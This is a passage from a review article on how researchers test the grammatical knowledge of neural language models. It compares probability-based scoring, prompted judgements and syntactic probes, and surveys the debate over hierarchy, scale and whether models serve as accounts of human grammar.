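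*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes BLiMP's templates for producing implausible sentences with little structural variety. Warstadt and colleagues admit that sentences like "Sam ran around some glaciers" are odd, but argue that the comparison is fair because both sentences in a pair are equally odd. Equal oddness prevents a systematic advantage for either sentence, but odd sentences can still make the test less reliable. In MultiBLiMP, the more surprising a sentence was, the less clearly models preferred the correct version.

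The oddness of BLiMP's sentences may also help explain why perplexity and BLiMP scores diverge. In the experiment from *Finding Structure in Language Models*, the Transformers predicted Wikipedia much better than the LSTMs when both were trained on the unfiltered text, but their perplexity on BLiMP's grammatical sentences was slightly worse (50.4, against 49.1 for the LSTMs).

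## When probabilities, prompted answers and probes disagree

BLiMP scores, like most of the results so far, come from comparing the probabilities of two sentences. Researchers can also ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical, or train a classifier to read syntax from its internal states. These methods can disagree sharply. In 2023, three OpenAI models did barely better than chance when researchers asked them about 80 English sentences. The next year, another team found that two of the same models nearly always gave the grammatical version of such sentences the higher probability. Part of the conflict disappears once it is clear what each method tests:

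| Method | Question |
|---|---|
| Compare the probabilities of two matched sentences | Does breaking the rule make the sentence less likely for the model? |
| Compare the right and wrong forms of many verbs, counting each verb equally | Does the rule hold for any verb? |
| Do the same, but weight verbs by the model's own probabilities | How often would the model make the error in use? |
| Ask the model for a verdict | Can the model judge a sentence when asked? |
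| Train a classifier (a probe) on the model's internal states | Do those states contain the syntactic information in a form that is easy to read? |

### Asking about 80 sentences

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3 (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003), "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They tested eight phenomena, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each, and gave every sentence to each model ten times. Some of the phenomena involve distant words, such as agreement past a distracting noun and center embedding, while others concern things like adjective order.

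| | Correct answers | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| davinci3 | 55.6% | 89.1% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% |

Half the sentences were grammatical, so these figures imply that davinci3 accepted about 95% of the grammatical sentences but also about 84% of the ungrammatical ones. None of the models did better than chance on ungrammatical sentences overall. Eighty English speakers given the same task were far more accurate on the ungrammatical sentences but not significantly better on the grammatical ones.

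When asked about the same sentence repeatedly, the models also changed their answer about a fifth of the time. Dentella and colleagues argue that a speaker who has learned a rule applies it consistently. Their human participants became more consistent with repetition, but the models did not.

The instability is weaker evidence than the low accuracy, because chat systems usually sample their answers at random according to their probabilities. A model that always gave "yes" a probability of 0.88 would give a different answer from the previous one in 2 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 21% of trials. The bias toward "yes" is harder to attribute to sampling, because the share of "yes" rose to 85% when the researchers counted only each model's most frequent answer to each sentence.

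### The same constructions, scored by probability

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that the prompt tests more than grammar, since a model also has to know what "grammatically correct" means. They paired each of the 80 sentences with one that differed only in the feature under test, and compared the two probabilities. The models scored at or near 100% on everything except center embedding. Also, the more probable a sentence was relative to its partner, the more participants had accepted it, with a correlation of 0.74 for davinci2 and 0.67 for davinci3.

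People also had trouble with center embedding, judging only 47.1% of these sentences correctly. One of the ungrammatical sentences begins "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired as a spokesman was ...", without a verb such as "won" to say what the athlete did. People tend to overlook a missing middle verb. Sentence length may have been a further problem for the models. If the grammatical partner sentence contains the extra verb, it is one word longer, which lowers its total probability.

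Hu and colleagues also questioned some of the original study's labels. For example, the study counted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of participants accepted them. They then repeated the prompting with the exact instructions that people had received, which asked for C (correct) or N (not correct). With these instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people. Davinci3 lost its bias towards "yes", but it and davinci2 stayed near chance, even though both had done very well when tested using probabilities.

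In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) object that fewer than half of the sentences in the new test came from their study. This objection is weak, because making pairs requires adding sentences. They also found that the new team had scored the answer "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct use of the letter C. How much this affects the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 depends on how many such answers there were, but it does not affect the probabilities. Their main objection is that choosing between two sentences is easier than judging one.

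### Prompts and probabilities side by side

An earlier experiment helps to separate the effect of asking a model a question from the effect of comparing two sentences. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) tested davinci2, davinci3, an older GPT-3 and three sizes of Google's Flan-T5. Their grammar test used 735 sentence pairs from SyntaxGym and BLiMP, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They first compared the probabilities of the two sentences. Then they used two kinds of prompt, each in three wordings. One asked whether a single sentence was good English, and they checked whether "Yes" or "No" was the more probable next word. The other showed both sentences and asked which was better.

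Measuring the probabilities directly was nearly always the most accurate method. Every model that was above chance with prompts did better when it was shown both sentences than when it was shown one. Some of the gap in the exchange in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) therefore probably comes from comparing two sentences instead of judging one. But prompting with both sentences was still less accurate than measuring the probabilities, so prompting itself also lowered accuracy.

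Measuring probabilities directly and prompting the model gave different results even for next-word prediction. A model may give a word one probability after "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large", and another when a prompt quotes this beginning and asks for the most likely next word. The two measures generally correlated less as tasks moved further from next-word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that failing a prompt does not show that a model lacks a grammatical generalization. They gave the models no worked examples, which might have improved the answers. They also left out chat models because OpenAI did not provide those models' probabilities. Outsiders may only be able to test such models by prompting them.

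*How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) is more favourable to prompts. Two methods performed best in its comparison. One inserted each sentence into a fixed template and measured the probability of the whole text. The other compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" after a question, and was less sensitive to the number of tokens in a sentence. The paper recommends combining the two. All the methods had trouble when the ungrammatical sentence contained the same words as the grammatical one in a different order.

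Larger models also answer prompts more accurately. GPT-4 outperformed people in the PNAS exchange and was nearly perfect on English parasitic gaps in the 2025 study mentioned earlier. So the low scores from 2023 are a poor guide to how well later models can judge sentences.

### Why no cut-off works

Leivada and colleagues argue that a sentence either breaks a rule or does not, and that people can tell which without seeing a second sentence. If surprisal reflects grammaticality, some cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off they found in the data of Hu and colleagues classified only 60% of sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3.

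Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, show why a cut-off can fail even if a model has learned the grammar. In their theory, a writer has a message m and usually expresses it grammatically, but occasionally makes an error. After some simplifying assumptions, the probabilities of a grammatical sentence s and an ungrammatical sentence s′ are

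P(s) ≈ P(m)  and  P(s′) ≈ (ε/K) × P(m′)

where ε is the probability of an error, K is the number of different errors that the writer could make, and P(m′) is the total probability of the messages that a single error could turn into s′.

In a well-matched pair, the two sentences express practically the same message, so m and m′ are equally probable and cancel out. If ε is 0.01 and K is 10, the grammatical sentence is 1,000 times as probable as its partner. But if the sentences are unrelated and m′ is 10,000 times as probable as m, the ungrammatical sentence is ten times as probable as the grammatical one. For example, a model could reasonably give "He went to the store herself" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store herself", because people write about "he" far more often than about Cordelia. GPT-2 similarly gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge".

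The researchers tested the theory on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As predicted, the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair rose and fell together, and pairs with a larger difference in log probability tended to have a larger difference in human ratings. GPT-2 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chose the right sentence in about 80% of the English pairs. When the researchers mixed all the English sentences together, the scores of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlapped heavily. They tried five scores, some corrected for length or word frequency, but even with the best one, a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time.

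These results support the theory only moderately. The sentences in a pair share most of their words, so their probabilities would rise and fall together even in a model that used only word frequencies. A single probability cut-off would also fail to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in such a model, so this failure is not evidence for or against grammatical knowledge. Comparing the sentences in a matched pair is more informative because it shows whether the wrong form makes the sentence less probable, although a model can still pass without having learned the rule.

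The theory assumes that errors are about equally likely whatever the message. Hu and colleagues mention triple center embedding as a possible exception, and verbs after an attractor may be another. If writers used the wrong form for one in every 20 such verbs, a model that predicted their text perfectly would make the right form only 19 times as probable as the wrong one. A narrower margin between the two forms after an attractor is therefore compatible with full knowledge of the agreement rule, but a preference for the wrong form is harder to reconcile with that knowledge.

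### Any verb, or the verbs a model would use

Even with matched sentences, a score depends on which verbs the researcher tests. As reported earlier, Newman and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they replaced a handful of verbs with more than a thousand. They proposed two scores for two purposes. The first counts every verb equally and gives the percentage for which the right form is more probable than the wrong one. The second adds up the probabilities of all the right forms:

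weighted score = Σ p(right form) / Σ [p(right form) + p(wrong form)]

The two scores can rank models in opposite ways. Suppose two models continue "The dogs near the gate" with these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| Right / wrong form | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| bark / barks | 0.300 / 0.010 | 0.110 / 0.090 |
| sleep / sleeps | 0.020 / 0.030 | 0.050 / 0.040 |
| drool / drools | 0.004 / 0.006 | 0.012 / 0.008 |
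| shiver / shivers | 0.002 / 0.003 | 0.008 / 0.007 |
| Equal weights | 25% | 100% |
| Weighted by probability | 87% | 55% |

Model A applies the rule to only one verb, but it would use that verb nearly every time, so it would rarely make an error. Model B gives the right form of every verb a higher probability than the wrong form, but by such small margins that 45% of the verbs it produced from this list would be wrong. Both models would get full marks on a test that used only "bark".

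Real models resemble A more than B. When a prepositional phrase came between subject and verb, GPT-2 XL scored 76% with equal weights and 84% with weighting. In sentential complements, one version of BERT scored 67% with equal weights and 92% with weighting. The original test used only three verbs, including "like". After "The senators that the skater", this BERT wrongly gave "like" a higher probability than "likes". But it gave "meets", "encounters" and "sees" higher probabilities as continuations, and it got all three right.

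Many text generators discard improbable words before choosing one, which hides the remaining errors. On object relatives, BERT's weighted score rose from 91% to 97% when the researchers kept only the most likely words, up to 60% of the total probability. Fluent output is therefore weak evidence that a model can inflect an unusual verb. The weighted score also covers only present-tense forms, so it would not register a model's use of "saw", which avoids the agreement problem.

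### Reading a tree from internal states

The classifiers that researchers trained on the LSTM's internal states read off a single fact, the number of the coming verb. A structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019, tries to recover all the links in a sentence's dependency tree. If the model represents words i and j by the vectors hᵢ and hⱼ, the probe computes

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

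and training adjusts the matrix B, but not the model, until d is close to the number of links between the two words in the tree. For a new sentence, the probe connects all the words into the tree with the smallest total distance. Its score is the percentage of correct links.

In "The mouse by the cat moves", "moves" is one link from "mouse" and two from "cat". A probe that attached "moves" to "cat" instead of "mouse" but recovered the other four of the five links would score 80%, even though it missed the only link that matters for agreement.

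Agarwal and colleagues trained three kinds of syntactic probe on each of their 32 models and found that the models whose syntax trees the probes could recover more accurately did not do better on BLiMP. Probe scores explained at most 5% of the differences in overall BLiMP accuracy, and even that could be chance. They predicted scores on subject-verb agreement and filler-gap dependencies no better. Two of the probes did predict scores on agreement between pronouns and their antecedents. However, a control probe that read only similarity in word meaning predicted scores on irregular verb forms, so an isolated correlation is weak evidence.

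The researchers then checked, for individual sentences in four of the hardest BLiMP sets, whether a probe found the link that the pair depends on, such as the one between subject and verb, and whether the model preferred the grammatical sentence. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes disagreed in 40% to 60% of cases for most models. The expected rate of disagreement depends on how often each outcome occurs, so these figures alone don't show that the two are unrelated. If a probe finds the link in 60% of sentences and the model chooses correctly in 90%, the outcomes must disagree at least 30% of the time, and would disagree 42% of the time if they were unrelated.

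The comparison across all 67 sets is more convincing. Only eight sets had at least five models whose probe scores were significantly better on the sentences they got right. This is strong evidence that such probes cannot replace tests of a model's choices. The models might still use syntax to choose, but encode it in a form that these probes cannot detect. A probe can also find information that a model never uses, and ruling that out takes an intervention like the one on the LSTM.

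### Probes weaken with distance

Long-range dependencies are particularly hard for structural probes. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained probes on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and the larger BERT. The probes recovered fewer links when the linked words were farther apart or deeper in the syntax tree, while the words' surprisal made little difference. In sentences like "The mouse quickly and silently moves", which contain no other noun, a distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject-verb link by about 40 percentage points.

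In their sentences with prepositional phrases, the probe found the subject less often when the last noun before the verb had the same number as the subject. Language models show the opposite pattern, making more agreement errors when the numbers differ. A likely reason is that the probe is applied to a sentence that already contains the verb, and the verb's number helps identify the subject when only one noun matches it. A language model predicting the verb doesn't have this cue, so the probe and the agreement test pose different problems even on the same sentence.

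*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) measured how well probes recovered each type of syntactic link in five models, including BERT, GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. On average, accuracy fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off, but the pattern varied by relation. Probes recovered the link between a verb and its object better than the link to its subject, and did worst on links between clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them". Relations with more varied head words were harder to recover, even after the researchers allowed for distance, whereas frequency did not explain the ranking.

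Some of this decline may come from the probes themselves rather than from the models losing track of distant words. When more words stand between two related words, the probe has more wrong links to choose from. In MultiBLiMP, distance did not weaken the best models' preference for the correct verb, but the comparison is indirect because that test used other models and sentences.

### A probe for grammaticality itself

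In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) looked for a direction in a model's internal states that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, rather than trying to recover trees. Using 1,600 example sentences, they averaged the states separately for the grammatical and ungrammatical ones, took the difference between the two averages as the direction, and classified each new sentence by its position along it. This method can classify a single sentence without prompting the model, so it comes close to the absolute judgement that Leivada and colleagues demanded.

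The researchers took the examples from linguistics articles and a textbook, and tested the probe on BLiMP in 25 models. It beat a probe trained on shuffled labels by at least five points in 13% of the BLiMP sets for the smallest model (14 million parameters) and in 94% for Qwen3 (14 billion). Its classifications of single sentences were generally less accurate than comparisons of probability within pairs. When the probe was also used to compare pairs, it ranged from 13 points worse than probability to 7 points better, and larger models tended to do better.

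The probe did more than detect probable sentences. In one experiment, Li and Kim trained it on unusually improbable grammatical sentences and unusually probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability should then have failed on new sentences, but average accuracy fell by no more than 3.2 points in any model. Probes trained on one grammatical contrast worked on another 56% of the time, but they also worked on contrasts in meaning, such as true and false or plausible and implausible, 11% of the time. Meaning therefore affects this measure too, though apparently much less than it affects the probability of a sentence.

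## What the failures show about capability: the dispute

Researchers who accept the same test results disagree about what those results mean. Linzen, Kuncoro and Dyer have argued that networks that read a sentence word by word need, or at least benefit from, a built-in preference for phrase structure. Gulordava, Baroni and later advocates of scale attribute the errors to weak training and too little text. Katzir, Chemla, Leivada and other linguists think that even a model that passes the tests can be a poor account of human grammar. Lampinen, Futrell, Levy and Mahowald attribute many errors to test conditions or processing limits rather than missing knowledge. These researchers are partly answering different questions, so a result that undermines one position may not affect another.

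### A preference for hierarchy

In 2016, Linzen and colleagues thought that eliminating agreement errors might require a more expressive architecture than the LSTM, partly because harder training data had helped only to a limited extent. When they retrained the number-prediction network only on sentences with at least one noun between subject and verb, its error rate with one attractor fell from 4.1% to 3.0%. But it improved only mildly on sentences with more attractors, so training on difficult sentences did not seem to give it a general rule.

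Such a network might lack a suitable inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over others that fit the same data. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, tested this with training data that two rules explain equally well. In one task, forming questions, "The boy is hungry" becomes "Is the boy hungry?" whether the rule is to front the first auxiliary or the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules differ on "The boy who is crying was hurt", where fronting the first auxiliary gives "Is the boy who crying was hurt?"

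Every design choice the researchers varied affected which rule the networks learned. Even LSTMs and GRUs, which are similar gated networks, differed in which rule they tended to learn. Only a tree-structured design consistently favoured the hierarchical rule, on both the question task and a second task about verb tense. The researchers concluded that generalizing as people do requires syntactic structure in the architecture. Kuncoro and colleagues had made a weaker claim in 2018. They found that LSTMs learn long-range agreement "provided they have enough capacity", and that building trees makes them better at it.

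*GiLT* (2026), which adds graphs of the links between words to a Transformer, provides evidence for the weaker claim. One version scored 7.6 points higher than the plain model on Hu and colleagues' syntax suites, while a larger plain model hardly improved. But the same version gained only 0.6 points on a tenth of BLiMP. In Wang and colleagues' scaling study, the advantage of trees shrank to about two points at a billion parameters. Trees can help, but these results do not show that a model needs them.

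*How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes more direct evidence against the stronger claim. Ahuja and colleagues trained language models on English-like text in which every verb stood next to its subject. The text included sentences like "I saw the key to the cabinets" but none like "The key to the cabinets is on the table". A model could have predicted every verb form in training by making it agree with the nearest noun, but the models still preferred "is" after "The key to the cabinets".

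In 2018, McCoy and colleagues found that recurrent networks trained to turn statements into questions learned the rule based on word order. Ahuja and colleagues later trained models on the same data with a different, more realistic objective, and these models learned the hierarchical rule. A preference for hierarchy can therefore come from the training objective, without any trees in the architecture.

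### Training and scale

In 2016, Linzen and colleagues thought it unlikely that a shortage of training data explained the failures, because Google's language model had several hundred times as much data as their number-prediction network yet seemed to do much worse. That argument became much weaker when Kuncoro and colleagues retested the Google model and found far fewer errors. Gulordava and colleagues weakened it further with better-trained LSTMs.

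Linzen, who also co-wrote that 2018 study, has since worked on papers that support different sides. The clearest change concerns next-word prediction. The 2016 paper concluded that this objective was not sufficient for learning structure-sensitive dependencies. *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* (Timkey, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which Linzen co-wrote, credits prediction with the core language abilities of today's large models and adds that it "may well serve as one of the fundamental signals children use".

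Advocates of scale can also cite a finding about neural networks in general. As researchers made networks larger, errors on new data first fell, then rose, then fell again. The first fall and the rise fit the older view that a learner able to consider too many hypotheses will memorize its training data and fail on anything new, but the second fall does not. Futrell and Mahowald's explanation is that larger networks can represent more hypotheses but also seem to be more strongly biased toward simple ones.

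This makes it plausible that scale supplies some of the bias that Linzen and colleagues wanted to build in. But it is not direct evidence about syntax, since a simple hypothesis, such as "agree with the nearest noun", need not be hierarchical. Enlarging the network also did little for van Schijndel and colleagues' LSTMs beyond 400 units per layer, or for the plain Transformer in *GiLT*. Graichen and colleagues find that larger Transformers and those with more training text generally score higher on BLiMP, but model size and the amount of training text usually increase together.

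### Models as accounts of human grammar

In 2023, the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, replied that people learn language from several orders of magnitude less data than these models, and that how they do so is the central mystery a theory of language learning has to explain.

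Higher scores from a model trained on a trillion words do not answer the objection. At 30,000 words a day, the figure Wilcox and colleagues used, a child hears about 11 million words a year and 110 million by the age of ten. The model has received about 9,000 times as many, which would take a person over 90,000 years to hear.

The objection does not apply to every model in these experiments. The LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues learned a good deal about agreement from about as many words as an eight-year-old has heard. For filler-gap dependencies, the results at this scale are mixed, and Lan and colleagues argue that the failures are evidence of a linguistic bias in children. Word counts are also a crude way to compare models with children, because children hear tone of voice, see what people are talking about and get replies, while the models in these experiments had only text.

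Another objection is that networks are too flexible to explain anything. If a model could learn impossible languages, ones that no people could speak, as easily as it learns English, its success with English would do little to explain why human languages are as they are. Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, tested this in 2024 with altered versions of English. Every impossible version was harder for the models to learn than English. Futrell and Mahowald do not conclude that models can learn only human languages, and they doubt that people are limited to them either. In a 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues, people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian.

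In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply to 25 commentaries on their article. One commentary calls language models "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic and learn from strings of words. Futrell and Mahowald answer that a system trained on strings can still represent trees, just as children who hear only sounds learn more than patterns of sound. But they agree that models do not replace linguistic theory, and they don't think models disprove innate biases. They claim that the biases needed to learn a language can be soft preferences, some also useful for other tasks, instead of strict rules that apply only to grammar.

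This narrows the disagreement with Lan and colleagues considerably. Both sides accept that a learner needs some bias. They still disagree about whether a general-purpose network has enough of the right kind to learn what children learn from the same amount of language. The answer depends on experiments with small corpora, not on the scores of the largest models.

Leivada and colleagues argue that a speaker who knows a rule can tell whether a single sentence breaks it. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, objects that children use language in sophisticated ways before they can make such judgements explicitly. If children count as competent speakers, a model's inability to make them cannot show that it lacks grammar. This objection succeeds against using prompts as the only test, but not when the model's probabilities are also wrong.

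### Competence and performance

Linguists have long distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge with limited memory and attention. Someone who fails to understand a sentence with three nested clauses may still know the rule for nesting. Futrell and Mahowald apply similar reasoning to models. A sentence's probability depends on grammar, word frequency, length, plausibility and limits on processing, and so do human judgements.

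Some linguists object that the distinction makes no sense for a language model. A person who misreads a nested sentence can reread it and often gets it right the second time, but a network given the same words again computes the same probabilities. On this view, a model's error always reflects a flaw in what it has learned.

The LSTM's number units, however, suggest that its errors came more from failing to use information than from lacking it, since the long-range units almost always held the right value even when the network chose the wrong verb. Lampinen's experiment supports the same view, because a few example sentences were enough to improve a Transformer's answers. Millière also considers it premature to dismiss language models on the ground that they capture only performance.

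But any failure can be blamed on performance unless the explanation also predicts what will remove the error. A person might need more time or a pencil, while a model would need help that does not give away the rule, such as a clearer prompt, an intermediate step of reasoning or a shorter sentence with the same structure. If accuracy stays low with all of these, missing knowledge is the better explanation. LSTMs come close to this case when a reflexive is separated from its antecedent by a relative clause, because they still did badly after Noji and Takamura had corrected them on reflexives throughout training.

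### What a failed test can establish

GPT-2's results on agreement show how much depends on the comparison. Futrell and Mahowald use test sentences based on those of Marvin and Linzen and score the same probabilities in two ways:

| Comparison | Singular | Plural |
|---|---|---|
| "Is" against "are" after the same subject | 79% | 100% |
| The same verb after a matching and a mismatching subject | 100% | 95% |

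GPT-2 gave "are" a higher probability than "is" in about a fifth of the sentences with a singular subject. Yet "is" was always more probable after a singular subject than after a plural one. Suppose "is" has a probability of 0.02 and "are" 0.03 after "The key to the cabinets", and "is" drops to 0.002 after "The keys to the cabinets". The model gets the verb wrong, but the singular subject makes "is" ten times as likely. Something else, perhaps the nearby plural or a general bias toward "are", outweighs the subject's effect.

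So the failed items do not show that GPT-2 ignores the subject. The second comparison does not show that it has mastered agreement either, because a user would still see the wrong verb. Chang and Bergen report that models' accuracy on long-distance agreement varies with the particular nouns, verbs and distractors, which is another reason not to conclude from a few sentences that a model lacks a rule. It can also be a mistake to conclude from correct answers that a model has one. Futrell and Mahowald point out that even a simple n-gram model does fairly well on parts of BLiMP, so passing those parts evidently does not require knowing a rule.

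A conclusion about an architecture requires failures from more than one network, and the evidence is stronger when the networks differ in random seed, settings and training text. By that standard, there is fairly good evidence that LSTMs are weak at handling reflexives across relative clauses, but poor evidence that they are weak at handling agreement across a prepositional phrase.

### Human scores without human reading

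A model can also match people's accuracy while processing sentences quite differently. Resnik makes this point, as do Nair and Phillips, in two of the commentaries on Futrell and Mahowald's article. Futrell and Mahowald expect some convergence because a hard problem tends to have few good solutions, but they concede that convergence has to be demonstrated. Resnik's counterexample is that sharks find prey by sensing electric fields, while dolphins do it by listening for echoes.

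Timkey and colleagues tested surprisal theory, which holds that people find a word difficult to read to the extent that it is unexpected. They recorded the eye movements of 368 people reading garden-path sentences such as "The suspect sent the file deserves further investigation after the murder trial", where "deserves" reveals that "sent" is not the main verb. The control version replaces "sent" with "who was sent".

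The researchers obtained 409 sets of surprisal values from Transformers, newer recurrent networks, RNNGs and LSTMs, including 125 LSTMs that were apparently the ones van Schijndel and colleagues trained. They used 40 ordinary sentences to estimate how much each bit of surprisal slows readers down, allowing for the length, frequency and position of words. They then used this estimate to predict the extra difficulty in the misleading sentences. The table shows averages over three types of misleading sentence, measured at the word that reveals the structure.

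| Extra difficulty compared with the control | Readers | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the word before moving forward | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| Backward eye movements from the word | 92% more | 8% more |
| Time until the reader gets past the word, after going back | 313 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal came close to explaining the delay when people kept reading, although the size of the human delay is uncertain (6 to 27 ms). It explained very little of the rereading. The same was true for object relative clauses, the construction that had troubled LSTMs. At "kids" in "The bus driver who the kids followed", readers looked back 154% more often than in the version with "who followed the kids", while surprisal predicted an increase of at most 24%.

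Better estimates of surprisal are unlikely to close the gap. At the word after "deserves", rereading added at least 419 ms. Even at an optimistic 12.4 ms per bit, that would require a difference of 34 bits, so the word would have to be about 17 billion times less probable in the misleading sentence than in the control. Under the model with the strongest effect per bit, the highest surprisal of any word in the test sentences was 25 bits. A curved relationship between surprisal and reading time wouldn't close the gap either, because words with the same surprisal caused much less rereading in ordinary sentences.

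Larger models trained on more text predicted smaller effects and so matched human readers less well. The tree-building RNNGs did no better than the others. The researchers suggest that people reread when they cannot fit a word into the structure they have built, and that repairing the structure takes effort that prediction does not capture. These results are strong evidence against treating a model's surprisal as a complete theory of human reading, but weaker evidence about what happens inside the models, since a network might revise its analysis of a sentence in a way that the surprisal of a single word does not reveal.

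### Syntax scores and other abilities

Many researchers hoped that better syntax would make models more useful, and Linzen and colleagues suggested in 2016 that applications might benefit from it, but the evidence is thin. *How to Plant Trees in Language Models* (2023) found that models' accuracy at forming questions correlated fairly strongly with how well they predicted text, and weakly but significantly with their average score on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. The correlation with how well they answered questions about a passage was not significant.

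The number of models was modest, so only a strong correlation would have been significant, and the absence of a correlation with question answering may be due to chance. The positive correlations could also arise because better-trained models tend to do better at everything. *How to Plant Trees in Language Models* draws no causal conclusion.

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) describes three attention heads that a language model uses for filler-gap dependencies. Strengthening their activity improved the model's scores on most of the filler-gap sentences in BLiMP that it had not already mastered. It also improved the model's scores on HANS, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. HANS is designed to catch models that rely on shared words, for instance by wrongly inferring "The lawyer slept" from "The doctor near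 the lawyer slept".

This links a syntactic mechanism to a different task, but one in which syntax decides the answer. In most tasks, meaning and context usually reveal who did what, so a model can do well despite errors on rare constructions. That would explain why Wang and colleagues' billion-parameter models with the best syntax scores were barely better than plain ones at answering questions and reasoning. Experiments that could settle the dispute are scarce, since only 19% of the studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed intervene on a model instead of just observing it.

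Current systems show that, contrary to some of the early pessimism, a system trained to predict strings can learn long-range structure without built-in trees. Systems built on next-word prediction now prove mathematical conjectures that had been open, often with formal proofs that a computer checks step by step. A formal proof is full of nested expressions and symbols defined many lines earlier, and the computer rejects it if they don't fit together.

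Proofs written by today's models do not affect claims about LSTMs, because virtually all of these models are Transformers. The proofs also leave open what next-word prediction achieves on its own, since developers usually train such systems further with other objectives, and a system that writes proofs can correct mistakes that the checker finds. They do not show how much a network could learn from the 110 million words a ten-year-old has heard, or why people go back and reread.
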